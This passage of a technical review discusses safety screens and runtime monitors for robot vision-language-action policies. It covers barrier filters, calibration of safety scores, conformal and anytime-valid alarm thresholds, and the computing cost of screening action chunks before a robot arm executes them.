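The constant *α* sets how fast the robot may use up its remaining clearance. With *α* = 2 per second, a gripper 5 centimetres from the glass may approach it at up to 6 centimetres per second. At 3 centimetres, the limit is 2 centimetres per second, and at the 2-centimetre margin it is zero. Movement away from the glass is unrestricted.

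A barrier filter checks the current command but not how correcting it affects the rest of the plan. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu et al., 2026) tested one on π0.5 and found that small corrections near an object often spoiled the grasp. With moving obstacles, part of the apparent safety came from robots that failed before they reached the obstacle. This filter also left the gripper commands unchanged, so it could not prevent an early release.

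VLA-Stem treats the chunk as a path to follow. A small controller receives that path, the arm's state, and each obstacle's position and size, then generates its own command at every step. Its reinforcement-learning reward depends on the distance to the nearest part of the path ahead, not on keeping to the schedule, so the arm can wait for an obstacle to pass or go around it. When Zou and colleagues instead rewarded the controller for matching the policy's commands step by step, average success on one task fell from 63% to 30%.

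Over three simulated tasks, each with fixed and with moving obstacles, the averages were:

| Method | Success without a collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6% | 74% |
| Barrier filter on the gripper's motion | 24% | 29% |
| VLA-Stem | 53% | 21% |

VLA-Stem's main advantage is that the robot still finishes the task, but the robot collides in a fifth of episodes even though the simulator supplies exact obstacle positions. In tests on a real arm, Zou and colleagues located the obstacles with printed markers, which a kitchen would not have.

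A corrected chunk is a new candidate, so the screen should score it again before the robot executes it. This is difficult with VLA-Stem, which decides each command as it goes and never produces a complete corrected chunk.

### Safe moves that lead to a dead end

A response to a low score can avoid the immediate danger and still leave the robot in a position where it cannot finish the task safely. For example, the arm might avoid a glass by moving the cup behind a box, where every route to the plate knocks something over. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call this a safe dead end. Their feasible-future decoder is meant to avoid such positions by choosing among the policy's candidates without altering the motion.

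In its simplest form, the ideal score of a candidate *a* is

score(*a*) = Pr(policy proposes *a*) × Pr(safe completion after *a*).

Suppose the policy proposes one chunk with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, and the chances of finishing safely afterwards are 20% and 70%. Multiplying gives scores of 0.12 and 0.21, so the less likely chunk ranks first. A robot cannot calculate the chance of finishing safely exactly, so the practical version, VICS-G, estimates it from the current observation and recent history.

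In six settings of Safety-CHORES, a simulated benchmark that includes navigation and fetching, VICS-G lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while its success rate stayed within 2.5 points of the original policy's. One episode that Nguyen and colleagues selected shows why both measures matter. The original policy failed to reach an apple and had a safety cost of 23. A decoder that checked only the next move ended the episode early with a cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11.

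VICS-G reconsiders an action only after an alarm, so it misses dead ends that don't trigger one. If no candidate passes its checks, it executes the policy's original action, so it cannot veto that action. The chance of safe completion applies only if the same policy stays in control. A person may easily handle a situation that is a dead end for the policy, which is a good reason to call for help.

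### Choosing a response by state

The right response depends mostly on what the robot is touching and who is within reach. The table below is a proposal based on these mechanisms and has not been tested as a whole. If several rows apply, the row for a nearby person takes priority, then the row for a held object. Lowering a slipping object requires a separate skill that none of these systems provides, so an engineer would have to add it.

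| State | First response | If the next chunk also scores low | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space, gripper empty | Draw another chunk, at most twice | Retreat a short way, then stop and call a person | Executing the best of several rejected chunks |
| Near contact | Execute only the commands before the danger if the screen can locate it, otherwise back out along the approach path | Stop clear of the object and call a person | Small sideways corrections just before a grasp |
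| Holding an object | If the grip is firm, keep the gripper closed and slow to a halt. If the object is slipping, lower it onto the nearest clear surface | Hold still if the grip is firm, and call a person | Sudden braking, opening the gripper, or waiting for new draws during a slip |
| Person nearby | Stop with the gripper closed, or ease away if the arm is pressing on the person | Stay stopped until an operator restarts the robot | Further attempts by the policy, or a retreat through space that the cameras cannot see |

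## Calibrating the score and setting the rejection threshold

How often a robot retreats, stops or calls a person depends on the rejection threshold, and even a change of 0.01 can matter, as it did for PAV. To choose a threshold well, an engineer has to know what the score's values mean and test the choice on episodes that were not used to make it.

### Ranking, calibration and the cut-off

A score ranks well if valid chunks usually get higher values than invalid ones. It is calibrated if its values match what happens: of all the chunks with a safety confidence of 0.8, about 80% turn out to be valid. If *C* is the confidence and *Y* is 1 for a valid chunk, calibration means

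Pr(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*, for every value *c*.

A cut-off is good if its rates of rejecting valid chunks and accepting invalid ones are both acceptable. Halving calibrated scores keeps the ranking but makes the scores miscalibrated. If 5% of chunks are invalid, a screen that gives every chunk a 0.95 confidence of being valid is perfectly calibrated but useless, because valid and invalid chunks get the same score.

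A good ranking does not guarantee a good cut-off either. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear readout of π0.5's internal activations to estimate how much of a task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. The paper compares this monitor with SAFE and with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video, on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. The detection figures below are for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

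| Detector | AUROC | Failures caught by mid-episode | Failures caught by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | 93.0% | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 92.3% | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 92.2% | 34% | 72% |
| Progress probe | 90.9% | 19% | 64% |

The AUROCs are within about two points of each other, but the detector with the highest AUROC catches the fewest failures by the middle of the episode. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would stop half of all successful episodes. Here it also uses each episode's highest score, so it doesn't measure how late the alarm came.

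### How well calibrated VLA policies are

Some policies produce their own confidence estimates, such as the probabilities that OpenVLA assigns to possible command values. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the chosen values just before the first movement and compared this average with how often the robot completed the task. They tested three versions of OpenVLA on three LIBERO suites, with 500 trials for each combination.

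Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts the trials into groups of similar confidence. It then averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its success rate. They also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). For the full-size model, the results were:

| Suite | Success rate | Calibration error | Calibration error with 20 rewordings | Brier score with 20 rewordings | Brier score of a constant guess |
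|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8% | 5.2% | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 0.197 | 0.183 |

Suites with higher success rates had lower calibration errors. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction lowered the error in every combination of model and suite, by more than 20% on average.

The last column, which is not from the study, gives the Brier score for always predicting the suite's success rate *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The policy's confidence does about as well as this constant prediction on one suite and worse on the other two, even with the rewordings. The constant prediction requires recorded trials to find the success rate, but it cannot distinguish one trial from another. OpenVLA's confidence before the first movement therefore seems to add very little information about which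 attempts will fail.

In Zollo and Zemel's experiments, calibration improved until about halfway through the episodes and then levelled off or got worse. Averaging the confidence over all the steps so far separated failures from successes better but increased the calibration error, because the averaged confidence was too high for failures. The calibration error also varied up to fivefold between components of the command, such as wrist rotation and gripper opening. Correcting each component separately lowered the overall error more than applying one correction to all of them.

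Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot execute a short opening stretch that is certified as safe, then judging its confidence. In a stricter version, illustrated with a wine bottle, the robot halts only if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is near an object. In the examples shown, this rule would have prevented some failures but also interrupted a successful grasp. The confidence concerns only task success, so even a perfectly calibrated 95% does not indicate whether the other 5% of attempts end in a harmless miss or a broken bottle.

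### Setting the threshold step by step

1. **Hold out episodes.** Record new episodes with the policy and tasks that the robot will face, and keep invalid chunks in their natural proportion. Divide whole episodes into a calibration set and a test set.
2. **Fit a calibration map.** This is a simple function that converts the score into a probability, using the calibration set only.
3. **State the error limits.** For example, the screen may pass at most 2% of invalid chunks and may interrupt at most one good episode in 20. The false-alarm rate that a team can afford depends on what the robot does after a rejection.
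4. **Choose a cut-off that meets both limits.** If none exists, the score has to improve.
5. **Freeze** the network, the map and the cut-off.
6. **Test once** on the remaining episodes. If the result leads to another change, the next test requires new episodes.

A common calibration map is Platt scaling, which turns a score *c* into

*g*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*wc* + *b*))).

The curve's two parameters, *w* and *b*, minimise cross-entropy on the calibration set. Huang and colleagues fit the same curve to VLAConf's score. The curve also corrects much of the overestimated risk caused by training on batches with extra invalid chunks.

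With a calibrated score, the cut-off can come directly from the costs of the two errors. Rejecting a chunk is worthwhile if

Pr(invalid) > cost of a false reject / (cost of a false reject + cost of a false pass).

If a broken cup is as bad as 50 needless retries, the screen should reject any chunk with a risk above 1/51, or about 2%, which means a safety confidence below 0.98. Pre-VLA's threshold of 0.275, read as a calibrated probability, would imply that a needless retry is 2.6 times as bad as executing a bad chunk. That seems implausible, so the threshold is better read as a setting on Pre-VLA's own scale.

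Strict limits on the false pass rate require a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, an engineer needs to test at least 149 independent invalid chunks and have the screen reject all of them. If 5% of chunks are invalid, that takes about 3,000 chunks, or 75 episodes of 40 chunks each. The real requirement is higher because invalid chunks often come from the same few episodes and so are not independent.

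### What a rejection means at different base rates

According to Sun and colleagues, Pre-VLA catches 98% of invalid chunks and rejects 4.91% of valid ones. These rates stay the same when invalid chunks become rarer, provided that the chunks within each class remain similar. The precision, which is the share of rejections that are correct, does change. For a base rate *π*, it is

precision = 0.98*π* / (0.98*π* + 0.0491(1 − *π*)).

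| Base rate | Invalid chunks rejected, per 1,000 chunks | Valid chunks rejected, per 1,000 chunks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 39 | 83% |
| 5% | 49 | 47 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 17% |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the same screen's rejections are therefore wrong. When 1% of chunks are invalid, five out of six rejections are mistakes, and an operator who has to check each one may soon stop looking carefully. The screen is still useful, because it lowers the share of executed chunks that are invalid from 1% to about 0.02%.

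The same formula shows why Pre-VLA's test set must have been about 11% invalid rather than the stated 20%. A share of 20% would give a precision of 83%, but Sun and colleagues report 72%. Solving for the base rate gives

*π*/(1 − *π*) = (0.72/0.28) × (0.0491/0.98) = 0.129,

so *π* is 11.4%. The two simpler versions of Pre-VLA give the same figure, and all three reported accuracies fit it. The discrepancy does not affect the two error rates.

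The precision also provides a rough test of calibration. If the safety confidence were a calibrated probability that a chunk is valid, every chunk scoring below 0.275 would be at least 72.5% likely to be invalid. The precision would then be above 72.5%, and probably well above, since many rejected chunks should score much lower. If Sun and colleagues used the same threshold in this test, the reported 72.0% means that the score overstates the risk even on their own test set.

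### Many checks in one episode

A false reject rate of 4.91% sounds low, but it applies to every chunk. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in an episode of 40 valid chunks is

1 − 0.9509<sup>40</sup> = 87%.

Keeping this chance at 5% would require a false reject rate of about 0.13% per chunk.

Real errors tend to cluster, because consecutive chunks come from similar scenes. If a few difficult episodes account for most of the false rejections, more episodes pass without any. Pre-VLA's results show little sign of this. The screen accepted between 79% and 90% of the chunks in each of its 60 successful episodes, so it rejected at least one chunk in every episode. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since a successful episode can contain invalid chunks. After a false rejection, Pre-VLA usually only has to draw another sample from the policy, whereas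 a robot that called a person after every rejection would have needed help in all 60 episodes.

### Pre-VLA's threshold ablation

The last step in Pre-VLA's ablation lowered the false pass rate from 5.0% to 2.0% and the false reject rate from 23.1% to 4.9%. Sun and colleagues credit this to converting the output into a probability and calibrating the threshold on a validation set, but a new threshold alone cannot lower both rates. If a screen rejects chunks that score below 0.4, for example, raising the threshold to 0.5 means it also rejects those between 0.4 and 0.5. Rejecting the invalid chunks in that range lowers the false pass rate, but rejecting the valid ones raises the false reject rate. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

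Platt scaling does not remove this trade-off. If the slope *w* is positive, it changes the scores but not their order, so any cut-off on the new scale rejects the same chunks as some cut-off on the old one. Lowering both error rates requires a score that ranks the chunks differently.

One possible explanation is that the map uses other inputs besides the safety confidence, such as the task or the predicted advantage. Suppose that valid chunks score 0.9 and invalid ones 0.6 in one task, but 0.5 and 0.2 in another. If the tasks are equally common, a shared cut-off of 0.55 misclassifies half the valid chunks and half the invalid ones. Separate cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.35 classify every chunk correctly. Alternatively, the last version may have come from another training run or used a different output of the network. Sun and colleagues do not give a formula for the map, so it is unclear from the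 results which explanation is right.

The origin of the validation set is also unclear, because Pre-VLA describes only a split into training and test data. The validation set may share episodes with the test set, which would be another leak. A more informative ablation would compare the false reject rates of Pre-VLA's three versions at the same false pass rate.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It does not require a calibrated score or examples of failures, and it can be applied to whole episodes.

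1. Collect *n* successful episodes that played no part in training the screen.
2. Record the highest risk score in each episode. This is the lowest threshold that would have let the whole episode run.
3. Sort these *n* values from smallest to largest.
4. For a false-alarm target *α*, set the threshold at the value in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 19 episodes and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful episode resembles the others, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The chance that it scores highest and triggers a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20.

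With 18 episodes, *k* would again be 19, but there are only 18 scores, so no finite threshold satisfies the guarantee. A target of 1% requires at least 99 successful episodes. Using each episode's highest score accounts for the many checks within an episode and any clustering among them.

The 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with a particular set can be higher. Nineteen episodes are enough for the formula but rather few for a real robot, because if the threshold is the highest of 19 values, there is a 13.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. With 99 episodes, this chance falls to 2.5%.

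### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only false alarms. If a screen assigned risk scores at random, a conformal threshold would still keep its false alarm rate at 5%, but it would miss about 95% of the failures in episodes of the same length.

Hidden safety violations in the successful episodes are a problem here too, because their high risk scores push the threshold up.

The guarantee also breaks under new conditions because it assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new episode comes from the same mixture of tasks, scenes and policy behaviour as the calibration episodes. A different camera position, a new task or an updated policy can shift all the scores. The screen's interventions also change what happens later in an episode, so the limit applies most clearly to the first false alarm.

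An engineer can reverse the method to limit missed hazards. With 19 independent hazardous episodes, the engineer would take the highest risk score from each and set the threshold at the lowest of these. A similar new hazardous episode would then have at most a 5% chance of staying below the threshold throughout. This method requires examples of failures and only covers hazards like those examples. If the highest threshold that catches enough hazards is lower than the lowest one that avoids enough false alarms, no threshold can satisfy both limits.

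### How SAFE and OGAM use conformal thresholds

The threshold in *SAFE* changes over time. The detector's simpler version adds up its results as the episode goes on, so even successful episodes reach higher scores later. A fixed threshold would be too lenient at the start or too strict at the end. SAFE instead uses

threshold at time *t* = *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *h*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average score of successful episodes at that time and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is a margin. The margin comes from successful episodes of familiar tasks. On those tasks, a new success should stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − *α*. SAFE is meant for unfamiliar tasks too, but there the assumption behind the guarantee no longer holds.

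*SAFE* describes an alarm as a failure declared with "nominal confidence" 1 − *α*. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the policy fails, so at *α* = 0.05 it need not be 95%. Suppose a detector catches 64% of failures and stops 5% of successes, as the progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues does. If half of all episodes fail, 93% of its alarms are correct, but if only 10% fail, 59% are.

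*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to the policy's visual attention. It measures how much of the attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on the strongest competing object, on the remaining objects and on the gripper. It compares these measurements over time with those from a successful episode, stretching time so that slow and fast executions can match. If the mismatch stays above the threshold for three seconds, the robot stops.

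To set the threshold, Darwish and colleagues left out one successful episode at a time and computed the lowest threshold that would not have stopped it. They then applied the conformal formula to these values with a target of 5%. They tested OGAM for each of four policies on 130 reworded instructions from LIBERO-Goal, using recordings that ran until the robot succeeded or 20 seconds had passed.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
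|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (5%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (3%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4%) | 5.0 s |

The false stops are close to the target, but this is weak evidence that the threshold would work elsewhere. For these numbers of successes, the formula itself leaves two to five calibration values above the threshold. All the episodes also came from the same ten tasks with fixed object positions.

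Darwish and colleagues claim no formal bound for this version, because it uses the same successes to estimate normal behaviour and to set the threshold. Using one third of the successes to estimate normal behaviour and the rest to set the threshold restores the bound. With this split, average detection fell from 87% to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96% to 84% for UniVLA. The results varied widely between random splits, because only 38 to 75 values were left for setting the threshold.

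The same stopping rule again produced between 3% and 5% false stops when applied to other signals. One of these, the policy's own uncertainty, caught only 15% of OpenVLA's failures but 91% of π0.5's. Most of the failures that OGAM missed were physical near-misses, in which the policy attended to the right object but the gripper failed to grasp it, and no threshold can detect such errors if the score does not reflect them.

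In another test, Darwish and colleagues combined familiar actions and objects into 87 new instructions, 24 of which were feasible. None of the four policies completed any of them, so there were no successes to calibrate on. OGAM is also closer to a runtime monitor than to a pre-execution screen. It ignores the first two seconds and then requires three seconds of mismatch, so it cannot stop the robot in the first five seconds.

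### Anytime-valid monitoring

Anytime-valid monitoring doesn't need the calibration episodes or known maximum length that a conformal threshold for whole episodes requires. It limits false alarms no matter how often the system checks or when it stops. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a learned safety function while the robot is moving.

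The function, *B*, is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If it is valid, its value does not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor bets against this claim. It starts with an evidence value *M* of 1 and multiplies it after every step by

1 + *λ* × (new value of *B* − old value of *B*).

The monitor sets the stake *λ*, which is never negative, before it receives the new value. If *B* is valid, the bets lose or break even on average. The probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*, by Ville's inequality. With *α* at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 20.

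With the stake *λ* = 1/*B*, *M* is the current value of *B* divided by its starting value. Suppose *B* falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and then climbs to 0.8. *M* ends at only 2, so there is no alarm. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the stake to recent changes in *B* and set it to zero while *B* is mostly falling. Ideally, *M* would stay at 1 during the fall and reach 0.8/0.04 = 20 during the climb. In practice, the monitor takes a few steps to detect the rise, so *M* grows less.

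The monitor was tested in simulation with π0.5 on three tasks, in 180 runs that each had an artificial fault, such as rotated movement commands or a constant force on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of these runs. When alarms triggered a protective stop, this fell to 11%. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. The stop did not help the robot complete the tasks, as it succeeded in 5.6% of the faulty runs with the stop and 6.7% without it.

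These results used *α* = 10% with a lower alarm threshold early in the episode, which raises the paper's bound on the false-alarm rate over 300 steps to 27%. With the standard threshold, which keeps the limit at 10%, the arm left the workspace in 22% of the runs. Because evidence takes time to build up, the arm also left the workspace before any alarm in some runs with a strong push or a large rotation, within 35 to 39 steps.

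An alarm means that *B* no longer behaves as expected, but it does not predict a hazard. Cao and colleagues point out that a robot can approach an unsafe state without triggering the monitor if *B* behaves as expected on the way. The guarantee also applies to each episode separately. Limiting the chance of any false alarm over 100 episodes to 5% means setting *α* to 0.05% per episode, which would raise the required *M* from 20 to 2,000.

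The same kind of bet could show when a chunk screen's frozen threshold has stopped working. Suppose the screen should falsely stop at most 5% of episodes, and an operator reviews every stop. The system starts *M* at 1, then multiplies it by 2.9 after each episode with a false stop and by 0.9 after any other episode. At a false-stop rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is 1, so *M* has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. False stops in the first three episodes would raise *M* to about 24. If the rate had risen to 30%, perhaps because someone had moved a camera, *M* would typically reach 20 after about a dozen episodes, and the engineer would know to recalibrate.

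## Time and computing cost

Screening lengthens every decision, and a rejection lengthens it further because the policy has to generate another chunk. If the attempts run one after another, the expected time per decision is

*T* = *n* × (*T*<sub>generate</sub> + *T*<sub>score</sub>),

where *n* is the average number of attempts.

Sun and colleagues measured all these quantities for Pre-VLA on LIBERO. Their policy, RynnVLA-002, took 614 ms on average to generate a chunk, and the screen took 184 ms to score one. The average number of attempts ranged from 1.28 on LIBERO-10 to 2.00 on LIBERO-Spatial, with a mean of 1.52 over the four suites. The formula gives a predicted time of 1.52 × (614 + 184), or about 1,210 ms, but the measured time was 1,098 ms, 79% longer than without screening.

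The prediction is about 115 ms too high. Pre-VLA does not score the first four chunks of an episode, which saves roughly 20 ms per decision on average. Most of the rest of the gap is probably because redraws reuse earlier computation, since the scene and instruction stay the same between attempts. To match the measured time, a redraw would have to take about 430 ms instead of 614 ms.

The checks take 184 ms each and account for about 260 of the 484 added milliseconds, even after subtracting the unscored chunks. That is slightly more than half, although Sun and colleagues, who reported these figures, attribute the added time mainly to the extra draws. If every chunk passed at the first attempt, a decision would still take 798 ms, 30% longer than without the screen.

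### Is Pre-VLA fast enough for real time?

Sun and colleagues consider the real-time requirements generally satisfied because decisions took less than 1,000 ms on three of the four suites. The overall average was 1,098 ms, so decisions on the fourth, LIBERO-Spatial, must have averaged at least 1,390 ms if the suites are weighted equally. The time the robot takes to execute a chunk is a more useful limit than one second. Pre-VLA's chunks have five commands, so this limit depends on the control rate.

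| Commands per second | Duration of a chunk | Time spent moving without the screen | Time spent moving with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 ms | 62% | 48% |
| 10 | 500 ms | 45% | 31% |
| 15 | 333 ms | 35% | 23% |
| 30 | 167 ms | 21% | 13% |

The percentages assume that the robot stands still while it computes. Even if it computed each chunk while executing the previous one, it could move without pauses at no more than 4.6 commands per second with Pre-VLA, or 8.1 with the policy alone. Neither is therefore fast enough for real-time control at the 15 or 30 commands per second common in this area. Such long pauses are acceptable only while nothing else is moving.

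Pre-VLA's screening adds more computing time than its shorter episodes save. On six tasks that the policy already performed well, Pre-VLA raised success from 86.5% to 90.7% and cut the average episode from 174.8 to 171.7 commands, a saving of less than one decision per episode. Each decision took 950 ms with screening. If the policy alone took its usual 614 ms per decision, total computing time per episode rose from about 21 to 33 seconds.

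### Timings of the systems

| System | Hardware | Without the screen | With the screen | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-VLA | RTX 5090s, separate ones for policy and screen | 614 ms | 1,098 ms | Mean computing time per decision, with redraws |
| WAtcher | Not named with the times | 92 ms | 124 ms | Policy time, plus 32 ms for Safe-Guard |
| HDH | One H100 | 681 ms | 718 ms | Median time per query, including the simulator |
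| GPT-6 Astra as judge | H100 for the policy, remote service for the judge | 681 ms | 7.4 s | As for HDH, plus network and service delays |
| GPT-5 as judge | As above | 681 ms | 27.7 s | As above |

These times are not comparable across systems. Hsieh and colleagues divided the duration of each episode by its number of queries, so their figures include the time the simulator took to execute the commands. That time may be substantial. *GAWM* (2026), a paper on a compact robot policy, reports that π0.5 took a median of 63.8 ms per chunk on an RTX PRO 5000 GPU. HDH screens a version of the same policy, so most of HDH's 681 ms was probably spent outside the policy.

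HDH adds 37 ms, which is 5.4% of the measured total but could be more than half of the policy's own computing time. About 11 ms of this goes to the second candidate, since choosing between two at random took 692 ms, and the other 26 ms goes to scoring. The delay is still small for a real robot, since the eight commands between queries last 533 ms on the Franka arm.

Of the two general models used as judges, GPT-6 Astra was almost four times as fast as GPT-5, but it would still have to be 14 times faster to answer within those 533 ms. An episode that reached the simulator's limit of 520 commands would take about 8 minutes with GPT-6 Astra and 30 minutes with GPT-5. Running a judge on local hardware would avoid the network delay, but probably not most of the computing time.

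Even timings measured without a simulator can leave out work that a screen needs. *Efficient-WAM* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes the architecture behind WAtcher's policy, reports 98 ms per chunk on an RTX 4090. This measures the time from prepared images to finished commands and excludes camera capture, data transfer and the decoding of predicted video frames. Safe-Guard needs decoded frames, so its running time, including decoding, has to be added to any such figure. The paper also reports 6.1 ms per command, which is 98 ms divided by 16 commands, but the robot still has to wait 98 ms for the first one.

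Running every policy on the same GPU does not make their timings fully comparable. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares seven policies on one GPU model, but three of them did not fit into its memory. The totals for those three are sums of parts that ran separately, so they do not show how quickly the complete policy would respond on that hardware.

Predicting images can be the slowest part of a check. *SelfWAM* (2026), another model that predicts both actions and video, took 324 ms on an H200 to generate an action chunk and 678 ms to generate the chunk together with the future video. It used ten denoising steps, compared with WAtcher's two.

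False alarms may delay WAtcher more than scoring does. In closed-loop trials, Safe-Guard rejected 5.3% of safe chunks, and each rejection triggers a retreat of up to 16 commands, or about a second. Averaged over all safe chunks, the retreat and the new decision add at most 60 ms per chunk, about twice the 32 ms that scoring takes. The arm also has to repeat the movement that the retreat undid.

### Ways to save time

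A screen can reuse the policy's image features instead of processing the images itself. HDH does this, which helps keep its scorer small. The published version computes these features in a separate pass through part of the policy, so avoiding this pass may save more time. However, a screen that reuses the features will also miss objects that the policy's image encoder does not register, such as a transparent glass.

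Generating and scoring several candidates in one batch can also save time. In HDH, for example, the second candidate adds little time. Pre-VLA draws its candidates one at a time, so five attempts would take 4.0 seconds by the formula. A batch of five would take much less, but it would waste computation in easy scenes, where the first chunk usually passes. Batching scores every candidate, although they all still depend on the same observation.

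Checking only before the gripper closes, as ContactGuard does, saves more time. An average Pre-VLA episode has about 41 decisions, and checking two instead of all 41 would lower the average scoring time from 184 ms to 9 ms per decision. But every other movement would go unchecked. Zheng and colleagues tested only the decisions made after the trigger fired, so their error rates exclude any contact that the trigger missed, such as a push with a closed gripper.

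Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Switch* that errors within long chunks concentrate where the robot changes from one part of a task to the next, for example from approaching to grasping. Their method, RACE, predicts when these changes will happen. A screen triggered by these predictions could check lifts and releases as well as grasps, although it would still miss collisions in the middle of a movement.

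Skipping a fixed number of early steps saves much less. Pre-VLA's 20-step exemption removes only about 12% of its checks on average.

### Scoring while the robot moves

Asynchronous screening hides the computing time by preparing and scoring the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. On the Franka arm, Hsieh and colleagues sent each query two commands early, which hides up to 133 ms at 15 commands per second. WAtcher's 124 ms would just fit in that interval. Pre-VLA would leave a 765 ms pause even if it started computing at the beginning of each five-command chunk.

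Longer chunks leave more time to compute. On a real robot, Yu and colleagues made the chunks four times longer and cut idle time to about a fifth. But errors when the robot switches subtasks grow with chunk length, so each safety score would have to cover movement that is harder to predict.

With asynchronous scoring, the gripper keeps moving between the observation and the start of the chunk. At 10 centimetres per second, it travels 1.2 centimetres if the decision takes 124 ms and 11 centimetres if it takes 1,098 ms.

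Some of the movement during a policy's delay is predictable. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a policy that compensates for its own delay by predicting the scene three to five commands ahead, or 100 to 167 ms at 30 commands per second. The prediction adds about 68 ms, for a total of 158 ms on an H100. A screen could use the same method to score each chunk from the position where it will start. The screen would still miss a person who reached in unexpectedly after the last image.

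With ContactGuard, the robot keeps executing its current chunk during the check, and the monitor has at most half a second to stop the robot before the gripper closes. This works if the rest of the approach is harmless. In a crowded cupboard, the arm might hit something before the monitor returns its score.

Very fast checks can run on every command just before it executes. Gupta reports that SafeContract's position and speed limits take about 13 microseconds per call. Pre-VLA's scoring takes roughly 14,000 times as long. The limits can stop a sudden jump in the commands even when a slower score is out of date, but they can't stop a slow collision.

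### Slow decisions and late scores

Average times are a poor basis for a safety limit because the slowest decisions often come at the most dangerous moments. Pre-VLA samples a new chunk when it rejects one, so it is likely to take longest when, for example, a gripper is about to miss an object. Five attempts would take about 3.3 seconds even if each resample took only 430 ms. These delays barely affect the average because most chunks pass on the first attempt.

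The 95th percentile is not strict enough either. In an episode with 40 decisions, scoring exceeds it twice on average. As with false rejections, only about 0.13% of decisions could be late if 95% of such episodes are to have no late scores.

HDH's 95th-percentile time per query was 796 ms, compared with 760 ms for the policy alone, so the screen did not noticeably increase the spread. But Hsieh and colleagues calculated time per query from the duration of whole episodes. If the percentiles describe these per-episode averages, they can hide individual delays. In an episode of 65 queries, an extra five seconds on one query would raise the average by only 77 ms.

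A safety screen should reject an action chunk if its score arrives late. In the HDH study, by contrast, the robot executed the first candidate chunk if a request to the language-model judge failed three times. That is reasonable when the judge only picks the better of two chunks, but in a safety screen, a network fault would allow unscreened chunks to run.

The following procedure is a proposal that applies the stricter rule:

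1. **Reserve time to slow down.** If the robot executes eight commands at 15 per second, keeping the last two for braking leaves 400 ms for the next decision.
2. **Limit redraws by time.** Start another attempt only if the remaining time covers a slow generation and a slow check. WAtcher could fit three average attempts into 400 ms, while Pre-VLA could not fit one.
3. **Act at the deadline.** If no chunk has passed, slow down along the approved path. Then choose a response according to what the robot is touching or holding, as after any other rejection.
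4. **Discard the late score.** Take a new observation and start again, because the old score describes a scene that may have changed.

The deadline timer should run on the robot's controller. If it ran on the computer that calculates the score, a crash there could stop both the safety screening and the timer.

### Training and data

Sun and colleagues trained Pre-VLA on eight H20D GPUs for 8 days, 16 hours and 43 minutes, including intermediate tests. This comes to about 1,670 GPU-hours, excluding the critic and the recorded episodes used to produce the labels.

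Much of that computation may have been unnecessary. The frozen backbone produces the same averaged vectors for a chunk in all ten training passes, unless the images change between them. An engineer could compute these vectors once, store them, and then train the two small heads on the stored vectors. At 184 ms per chunk, computing the vectors for the roughly 1.18 million training chunks would take about 60 hours on a single RTX 5090.

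HDH needs much less computation but has to collect new data for every task. A simulated episode has at most 65 queries, so the 100 rollouts for one task take no more than about 75 minutes at the measured speed. On the real robot, 150 episodes of up to 40 seconds take at most 100 minutes of movement, plus the time for an operator to reset the scene and record the outcome.

The time and computing required grow with the number of tasks because each task has its own verifier. Fifty tasks would require 5,000 simulated rollouts, so Hsieh and colleagues suggest training a shared verifier. ContactGuard similarly needs about 250 labelled grasp attempts for each of its four objects. After replacing or retraining the policy, an engineer should collect new rollouts to check HDH's verifier, and may have to retrain the verifier too, because its score predicts success if the old policy continues the task.

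## Testing whether the robot has become safer

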